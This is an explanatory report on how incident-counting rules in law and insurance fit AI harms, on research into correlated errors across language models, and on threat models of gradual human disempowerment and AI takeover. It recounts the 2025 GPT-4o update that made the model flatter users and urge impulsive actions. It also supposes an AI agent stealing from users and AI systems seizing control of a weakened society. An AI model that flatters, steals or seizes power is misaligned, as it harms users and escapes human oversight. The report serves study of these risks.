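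Incidents that are too small to qualify individually count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must look for such patterns every month, although the rule exempts very small firms and some others. The Commission explains that repeated failures with a similar cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

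A large bank's payment app might fail briefly in February and again in May because of the same bug. Each failure stops 60,000 customers from paying and costs the bank €60,000, and neither passes any of the thresholds. If the customers are different each time, the two failures together affect 120,000 people and cost €120,000. The bank must report them as one major incident.

Under this rule, an "apparent" root cause is enough, so the cause does not have to be proven. The failures also don't have to share a place or a human purpose, as they might under the unities test. But each firm assesses only its own incidents, so if a flaw in a shared AI model caused one small failure at each of a thousand banks, no bank would have a recurring incident to report. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping AI incidents by root cause in a similar way to DORA.

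The EU has a nearly identical rule for cloud providers, search engines, social networks and several other kinds of digital company. However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) requires recurring incidents to together meet a threshold for financial loss, so a social network would not have to add up injuries to its users from separate incidents.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

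OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly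 on harm by malicious users.

OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Neither post reports how many people the update harmed, if any. If it had seriously injured one user in five million, 100 people would have been injured. That is twice SB 53's figure of 50 if all the injuries count as one incident, but if each conversation is a separate incident, each falls far below that figure.

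Under the cause test, the injuries would probably count as one incident, because OpenAI made one decision to release one update. Under the effect test, each victim would count as a separate incident. A rule like DORA's would also add the injuries together, because they would share an apparent root cause and the update was live for less than a week.

The unities test is harder to apply. The update had a clear start and end, and the *Kuwait Airways* case suggests that losses can share an event even when their consequences continue for weeks. But the users were in different places, had different conversations, and decided separately what to do with the model's advice. The result also depends on the observer's viewpoint. An engineer at OpenAI watching complaints arrive would be in the position of Kerr's admiral, while each injured user would resemble the crew of one ship. Rix placed the observer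 in the position of the insured party. The closest equivalent under SB 53 may be the developer, which has to report the incident, and from the developer's position the update looks like one event.

However, the wording of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) suggests that releasing a faulty model is not itself the incident, and that a court should look at what the model did afterwards. The bill's definition mentions a developer's "deployment" of a model separately from the "single incident", which must involve the model "doing" one of the listed things. A developer could add that legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the draft, and that a court should not put them back by interpretation.

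This question would probably never arise in the GPT-4o case, because SB 53 was not yet in force and flattery is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. OpenAI's posts also omit the computing power used in training, so they do not establish that GPT-4o was a frontier model under the Act. The count would matter more in the earlier example of an AI agent that steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, because unsupervised theft is on the list. If one faulty update had set off all the thefts in an afternoon, the state would have a good case for a single incident. If the agent had chosen its victims one by one over a year, Kerr's point that a plan is not an event would help the developer.

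No court appears to have decided what "single incident" means in SB 53. GPT-4o's sycophancy is easier to treat as one incident than most cases, because the faulty version was available for only a few days. Milder flattery that continued for years would have no obvious start or end, and any harm it caused would look more like an ongoing condition than an event.

### How insurers treat AI losses that strike many clients

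Insurers can cover a thousand clients with much less money than it would take to pay them all at once, but only because few clients usually suffer a loss at the same time. A defect in a widely used AI model could cause losses for many clients at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) compares this risk to terrorism and nuclear accidents, for which governments have had to share the cost with private insurers.

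Many insurers want the option to exclude AI entirely. The *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked U.S. regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer might refuse a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

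In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for U.S. insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. An insurer that uses this wording doesn't need to count events, because it owes nothing for the excluded losses, however many there are. In July the office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

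More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. Insurers may not use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. As of July, the extent of adoption was unknown and no leading court case had tested the wording, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

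The exclusions are only indirect evidence of correlated failure. Insurers also lack data on how their clients use AI, and they face a growing number of lawsuits, most of them over issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. An insurer could want an exclusion for these reasons even if AI failures were independent.

Some specialised policies cover AI, usually for at most $25 million to $50 million per client. Under one of them, Munich Re's aiSure, the insurer and the client agree in advance on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system. The policy pays if the system performs worse than that, whether or not there has been an incident.

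## How far do AI systems fail together?

The insurers who fear 10,000 losses from one mistake are worried about correlation, a measure of how far two things vary together. If the correlation between two AI systems' failures is 0, knowing that one has failed doesn't help predict whether the other will, and if it is 1, either both fail or neither does. Most pairs are somewhere in between, and with thousands of systems, even a small correlation can make it much more likely that many fail together.

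### The arithmetic

Suppose there are N systems. Each system's failures have variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean), and every pair of systems has correlation r. The variance of the total number of failures is then:

N s² (1 + (N − 1) r)

The systems contribute N s² individually. The rest comes from pairs. Each system has N − 1 partners, and each pairing adds r s². The number of pairings grows roughly with the square of N, so in a large population the pairs can contribute more than the systems do individually.

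If 10,000 firms each have AI agents with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, the expected number of failures is 100 a year, whatever the correlation. The variance for each firm, s², is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the total variance, measures how far a year's total typically falls from the average. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every year brings between 80 and 120 failures. If the correlation between any two firms' failures, r, is 0.1, it rises to about 315. If all the agents fail together, it is about 995, with no failures in 99 years out of 100, on average, and 10,000 in the other.

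The average is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't reveal the risk of a bad year. Past experience may not reveal it either. Someone who watched the perfectly correlated firms for ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and might reasonably conclude that the agents were safe.

Dividing N by the bracketed term in the formula gives the effective number of independent systems. At a correlation of 0.1, the failure rate of the 10,000 firms varies as much as it would for ten independent firms. Adding more firms barely reduces this variation, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

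Even r doesn't determine how often many firms fail at once, because it describes only pairs. A correlation of 0.1 could mean that about 1,090 firms fail in one year out of eleven and none fail in the other ten, or that about 90 fail in an ordinary year and all 10,000 fail once in a thousand years. Both patterns have an average of about 100 failures a year and a standard deviation of about 315. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves more generally that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail at once.

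### Two sets of outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, and airlines, banks and hospitals around the world had to stop or slow their work. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. The fault had nothing to do with AI, but it is a clear example of a common cause, because a single file from one company crashed all these machines in one morning. OpenAI's GPT-4o update spread from a single source in much the same way.

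The outages of November 2026 are harder to interpret. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical problems that month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The U.S. government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

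Unrelated outages sometimes cluster by chance, so we can't judge whether five in a month is unusual without knowing how many comparable outages happen in an ordinary month. But systems can also share a cause without sharing a bug. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are uncovering software vulnerabilities and that organisations are racing to patch them, which can introduce new glitches. This could raise everyone's risk at the same time, even if each outage had its own bug, date and owner. That would resemble the bad year in eleven, but under a single-incident rule it would count as a run of separate accidents. Nobody has established that this happened in November.

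### Where the worry about monoculture comes from

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether employers who share an algorithm could face a risk like that of a farmer who plants only one crop and can lose the whole harvest to one pest. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a shared ranking that is more accurate than either private one.

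Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other does. Yet if both use it, the average quality of the two people hired can be lower than if both had used their private rankings. The firm that chooses second gets no new information from the shared ranking and takes the runner-up, whereas a private ranking might not have contained the same mistake. This can happen without a bug or outage, but only under certain conditions, and the loss in the model is modest.

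*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined whether systems built from shared components tend to all reject the same people. Sharing training data made this more common, but the results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed. Both papers appeared before most companies had started using large language models (LLMs), and neither determined how similar competing developers' models would be.

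### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of LLMs on two public leaderboards. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models would not seem alike just because both were usually right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, a pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

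A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A customer who switched from one to the other to spread the risk would have gained almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after allowing for shared developers and similar size. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure that accounts for the probability a model gives each answer and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The two papers are not fully independent evidence, since both drew on the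 same leaderboard.

A newer paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), studied more capable LLMs as judges that pick the better of two responses. Developers increasingly use such judges to train and test other models. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Five smaller models with freely available weights were right only 66% of the time on the same pairs, but the correlation between their errors was just 0.20.

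On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the three frontier judges' average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge.

Most of the evidence suggests that better models share more of their remaining mistakes, although this may not hold for every pair of models or every kind of task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an exception. It compared several models on 62 tasks, and the errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models' errors correlated at 0.90. With 62 tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be as high as 0.36, which is still far below 0.90.

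The 0.56 figure should not be used in the formula for the 10,000 firms, because it measures correlation on test questions that every model had to answer, while the formula requires the correlation between failures in a given year. Two hospitals' chatbots might make the same mistake about a drug, but they will fail together only if patients at both hospitals ask about it. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so they can fail together less often even if their errors are more correlated. Still, the correlations suggest that firms with different suppliers are less independent than they may think.

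### Questions that every model gets wrong

For thresholds, the most worrying case is when every system fails, because none is left to catch the error. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%, so the pairwise figures understated the chance that all the models would fail together. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

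*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that models from many sources did well or badly together, this time in a panel of nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. All nine were right on 290 items.

Some of these joint failures may come from the tests themselves. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that level, thirty models carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. The paper names several possible causes, including similar training text, the way the questions were built, and mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

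Models that fail tend to fail in the same way, and a wrong answer key is less likely to explain this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If a law firm had checked one model's wrong answer against the other fourteen models, they would often have given the same wrong answer.

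### Shared flaws or hard questions

Manish Raghavan, whose 2021 paper helped start this research, has since become one of its critics. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, just as two unrelated students will both do badly on the hardest exam questions. They reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent correlations between models shrank, and some became slightly negative.

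Correcting for question difficulty can also hide real correlation. A question counts as difficult if many models get it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share will look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models on their own, the models appeared unrelated, even though they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

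They concluded that the data from one leaderboard cannot answer the question. The other leaderboard has many more open models, and there they found clusters that matched the models' developers and families and that difficulty could not explain. So some monoculture exists, but the headline figures of 60% and 42% do not measure its extent.

Hossain and colleagues partly answer this criticism. They estimated question difficulty from the smaller models and adjusted the correlation between the frontier models' errors for it. The correlation remained almost unchanged on one set of questions, at 0.47, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Questions that are hard for all models therefore don't fully explain the overlap in errors, although questions that are hard only for the most capable models could still account for some of it.

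If every chatbot gets a question about a rare drug interaction wrong, patients everywhere may get bad advice, whether the cause is a shared flaw or the difficulty of the question. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because buying from several suppliers will not help if the question is simply hard. It would also be difficult to call the resulting injuries one incident if the difficulty of the question was their only common cause.

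Researchers have had a similar dispute about tasks with no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses from each model to each prompt. Responses from different models scored between 71% and 82% on average on a measure of similarity in meaning. When asked for a metaphor about time, many of the models wrote that time is a river.

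In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the 2025 paper compared these scores with the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, since any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and the critics do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, similar responses are not necessarily failures. For example, a thousand companies could have nearly identical slogans without anyone being hurt.

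### Whether variety helps

Buying models from different companies seems to lower the correlation between their errors only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 points on the other. Chen measured an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between families for 15 leading models. Hossain and colleagues tested frontier judges and found that those from different providers were about as correlated as three versions of Google's Gemini.

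Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. In the same experiment, the correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

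A better approach may be to look for models that write with different patterns. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their responses together, since combined text shrinks more when two models write with similar patterns. Across ten other tests, the pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as many excess shared errors as the pairs that differed least. How much the responses differed in meaning made almost no difference to shared errors.

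The association is fairly weak for individual pairs, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. It also comes from comparing existing models, and nobody has yet shown that a company could reduce joint failures in practice by choosing suppliers this way. Still, the association suggests that regulators would learn more from testing how suppliers' models fail than from counting the suppliers in a market.

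### When sharing a model does little harm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have overstated the danger of shared algorithms in hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm, although sharing one changes which ten. A shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because there is only one ranking to inspect. If independent rankings contain extra information, someone could in principle combine them into one shared ranking that does at least as well.

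In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, the effect on applicants of firms using similar hiring models depended on the number of jobs. At first, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its LLM ranked highest. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, even though the firms had picked their models at random. Independent random rankings would have excluded only 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable for the job. When each firm instead had one position to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the most popular candidates could choose among several offers.

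The firms did worst at hiring the strongest candidates when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest models from different companies. These were more correlated than randomly selected models, but accuracy mattered more than variety in that case. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also sets an upper bound on the loss in one mathematical model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

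This defence works because the number of jobs is fixed, so when one applicant is turned down, another is hired. It does not apply to the chatbot that gives wrong doses, because if every pharmacy's chatbot makes the same mistake, no other patients get better doses as a result.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated financial market to show that the same agreement between models can be useful or dangerous. LLM traders bought and sold a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the traders had accurate information, the market price followed the true value more closely as LLMs replaced traders who acted at random. The LLMs' agreement helped because they all corrected the price in the same direction.

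The researchers then showed every LLM trader a stream of comments claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only LLM traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Traders that had always moved the price in the right direction when comments were neutral now did so 42% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

All the LLM traders in each run used the same model and read the same comments, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of shared misinformation. It also had no human traders for comparison, and people can panic together too, as when banks all sell at once. In a separate test of seven models, however, Ross and colleagues found that the more capable models had more similar trading habits, whichever company had made them. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only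 about half the variance that a single model's habits produce.

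## Could people lose control of society without any incident?

Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, could happen without any mistake. Correlated failures, by contrast, involve errors that someone could in principle point to, such as a wrong answer or a mispriced asset. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and five co-authors, 2025) argues that AI could push people out of power while doing roughly what its owners asked. A version of the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describes the loss as global and permanent and states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

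People often hand over decisions without losing power. Shareholders who let a manager run their company, for example, can still vote to replace the manager. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they lose every realistic means of getting it back. Both could happen without a catastrophe, while people remain numerous and prosperous. Deciding whether this has happened is partly a moral judgement, because it depends on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

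### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions treat people as well as they do partly because of law and good will, but especially because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Those people can bargain, strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate, which gives institutions a reason to look after them.

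Rentier states, whose governments live largely on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens' work, are one piece of evidence. Many of them have given citizens little say. Norway is one exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs its people's labour for most things other than oil.

Culture may depend on human labour too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this one of the paper's great points. Beliefs and customs have had to keep people alive and productive, because a community that adopted ruinous ones would struggle to last. If AI did the work, ruinous beliefs could spread much further before anything stopped them.

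The next step assumes that AI will remove the need for people. This is a strong assumption, because machines would have to be better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, including management, art and companionship. If people remained essential to even a few important functions, they would keep some bargaining power.

Competition then shifts more decisions from people to AI. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One keeps a person in charge of every important decision and grows by 5% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 10%. After 20 years the human-run company has 28% of their combined business. After 50 years it has 9%, even though nobody forced it to give up business and it has grown to more than eleven times its original size. A government or an army that insisted on human decisions could fall behind its rivals in the same way.

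The example assumes that the gap in growth lasts for 50 years and that no law restrains the faster company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such laws might not come because the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another's drift away from human control. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose wages no longer fund it. AI also gives that state more influence over what citizens believe, so they find it harder to organise against the change.

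The result could be mild or severe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that the paper allows for both relative and absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, though they may still live well, like the owners of the human-run company. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure what they need. Chin's model of gradual loss of control describes the severe version, in which AI displaces workers until many people cannot afford to meet their basic needs.

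### Why no step has to be an accident

A bank might let AI approve its loans because the AI makes fewer bad loans. A ministry might have AI draft its regulations because officials can't keep up with the work. Some years later, a finance minister might tax AI profits more heavily because taxes on wages no longer raise enough revenue. Each decision is legal and deliberate, and each may be an improvement on its own. Nobody is hurt when the loan system goes live, and there is no malfunction to investigate.

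People could lose control of society even if AI systems never seek power or disobey anyone. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the online forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors argued that AI systems will mostly serve institutions, not individuals, and that institutions are less aligned with people than they seem. A model could follow a ministry's wishes perfectly while the ministry stopped serving the public's interests. This scenario differs from an accumulation of small misaligned actions, each of which goes against what someone wanted.

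Gradual disempowerment also differs from the effects of chatbots on individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, treats distorted beliefs and choices in particular conversations as "situational" disempowerment, and describes the gradual kind as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

The accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes does end in an incident, a shock that brings down an already weakened society. She contrasts it with "decisive" risk, in which a single superintelligent system with the wrong goal disrupts everything at once. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over computers, factories and power supplies to do so. Each gain makes the next easier. In the accumulative case, the disruptions come from many less powerful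 AI systems, each affecting a different part of society.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER" (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement). In the story, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people no longer trust governments or the news enough to cooperate in restoring order. Regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh's figures are illustrative and are not forecasts.

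An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 is also evidence of resilience, since trade and public services largely recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring. She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which early signals would show that a system was close to collapse.

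### The polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar scenario into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. The second is that these harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total damage will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

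The second claim does most of the work, and the main reason for it is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives four examples:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated attacks and accidents can use up the money and attention of the institutions that respond to them, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
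- Rich people can insulate themselves from the damage, which leaves those with the most power less reason to act.
- Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Bales describes three ways this could end. Power might concentrate in a few people, companies or countries. AI systems might seize control, which would be easier in a society already in crisis. Or competing groups might hand so many decisions to AI that no human is in control. Bales calls this last outcome systemic control loss, and cites Kulveit and Kasirzadeh in describing it. In that case, AI systems would be pursuing the interests of rival groups, or easily measured targets, such as economic output, that only roughly match what people want.

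Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate. The paper deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and sets aside most of AI's benefits. Bales also notes that some interactions might help, since a dramatic AI accident could lead to careful regulation. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such accident to prompt a response, which makes it more worrying.

### Where the three accounts differ

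Kulveit and colleagues worry about people being replaced. In their scenario, a society could become richer, calmer and better run while its people lose influence, without ever collapsing. Kasirzadeh worries about fragility, and her hypothesis by definition ends in collapse. Bales worries that society is becoming less able to respond, which could lead to either a sudden takeover or a long decline with no clear end.

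These differences affect what would count as evidence. If blackouts, frauds and market crashes became rarer over the next ten years, and societies recovered from them faster, that would count against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and Bales's claim about interaction. It would be little evidence for or against gradual disempowerment, because institutions that no longer need people might run smoothly.

A better test of gradual disempowerment would be whether institutions neglect people as they become less dependent on them. Researchers could ask, for example, whether governments that get less of their revenue from taxing wages become less responsive to voters. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing ways to estimate how much influence people have lost. Until those exist, their theory is hard to refute, because they can interpret a peaceful and prosperous decade as an early stage of disempowerment.

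### Whether people would fight back

In *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper, society slides towards disaster with little opposition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that this makes both scenarios unlikely to unfold as described, because their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas technological change has often provoked resistance that altered its course. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

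Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and fortunes depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese state controls companies more tightly, so AI may spread at different speeds and have different effects in each place.

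The "social singularity" of the title is a break in social life that people cause by expecting very advanced AI, and it could happen before such AI exists. If enough people believe that AI will leave them powerless, they might stop its development, which would keep the prediction from coming true.

Part of this criticism goes too far. People do riot in the MISTER story, but the riots speed up the collapse. Kasirzadeh also describes citizens resisting surveillance, though this only leads to more surveillance. She allows for temporary recoveries but describes no resistance that succeeds.

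The historical examples don't fully fill that gap. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters were able to win limits on AI because the studios needed them to write scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs has much less force, and under gradual disempowerment, that leverage is the first thing people would lose. Kulveit's paper also predicts that security forces equipped with AI would keep a potential revolution under control, but Jedlička thinks this dismisses conflict too quickly.

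The criticism is more convincing about the transition than about its end. For years, institutions would still need people while the trend was already visible, and the outcome might depend on what people did in that time. Jedlička concedes that some paths could still end in disempowerment. A society might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

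### Whether people would notice and change course

One objection is that even if people lose influence gradually, they will notice in time and vote for something different. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic asked what would stop a politician from winning on a promise to feed starving people instead of serving AI.

Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a later post, compares many such answers to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem always moves somewhere else. When told that workers may lose their economic power, people reply that the state will redistribute money. When told that the state may stop depending on its citizens, they reply that democratic culture will restrain the state. If culture is also changing, they turn back to the economy. Each reply relies on a system that, according to the argument, would weaken at the same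 time as the others.

This is a good reason not to assume that one institution will make up for another's failure, but it doesn't show that they will all fail together. A state could start to redistribute AI profits, or give citizens shares in AI companies, while voters still had the power to insist on it. The argument depends on the order and speed of events, and nobody has measured either.

The same critic doubted that people as a whole would lose power, because AI-run companies would still have shareholders, who would want their profits and could spend them as they liked. The critic thought power would probably concentrate in a few people's hands, and asked for a concrete story in which even the shareholders lose out. One author, answering a similar point, said that the slower the change, the harder it is to tell seizing power from growing to keep up with competitors. Another reply was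 that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions as much as they direct them.

These replies don't supply the story the critic asked for, so the claim that most people could lose influence is better supported than the claim that everyone could. The difference matters little for a single-incident threshold, because a few thousand shareholders could come to control nearly everything without an incident.

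Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, questioned whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment would be bad. The aristocracy lost much of its power through the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But when aristocrats lost influence, other people gained it. Whether the comparison holds depends on who gains influence this time and, if AI systems do, on whether they have interests that count morally.

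### Whether aligned AI would help

If the technical problem of alignment were solved, people could ask AI to help them keep control of society. In the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion, a critic argued that a board member with a capable and loyal AI adviser would ask whether a proposed change would leave the board powerless, and would oppose it out of self-interest if the adviser said yes. Shareholders and officials would do the same, so at least some people would keep their power without having to coordinate.

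One co-author called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed, and accepted that solving alignment might be enough. The remaining worry was that cooperation may be difficult. If rivals can easily agree to slow down, good advice may save them, but if agreement is hard, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Each company could know that replacing its staff will eventually weaken everyone, but also that it will go bankrupt first if it alone refuses.

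Another participant pointed out that such agreements may need nearly everyone to join. If half of the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues. Others thought that people who ignored good advice would only lose some of their share once, while people who listened would keep theirs. Who is right depends on the problem. Good advice can protect one person's investments even if nobody else takes it, but it can't protect a country from an arms race that its rivals insist on continuing.

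A defender of the paper argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will not survive. The critic answered that people could let a loyal AI decide for them and keep ultimate control. By the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that would not be disempowerment as long as people could still change the AI's instructions in practice.

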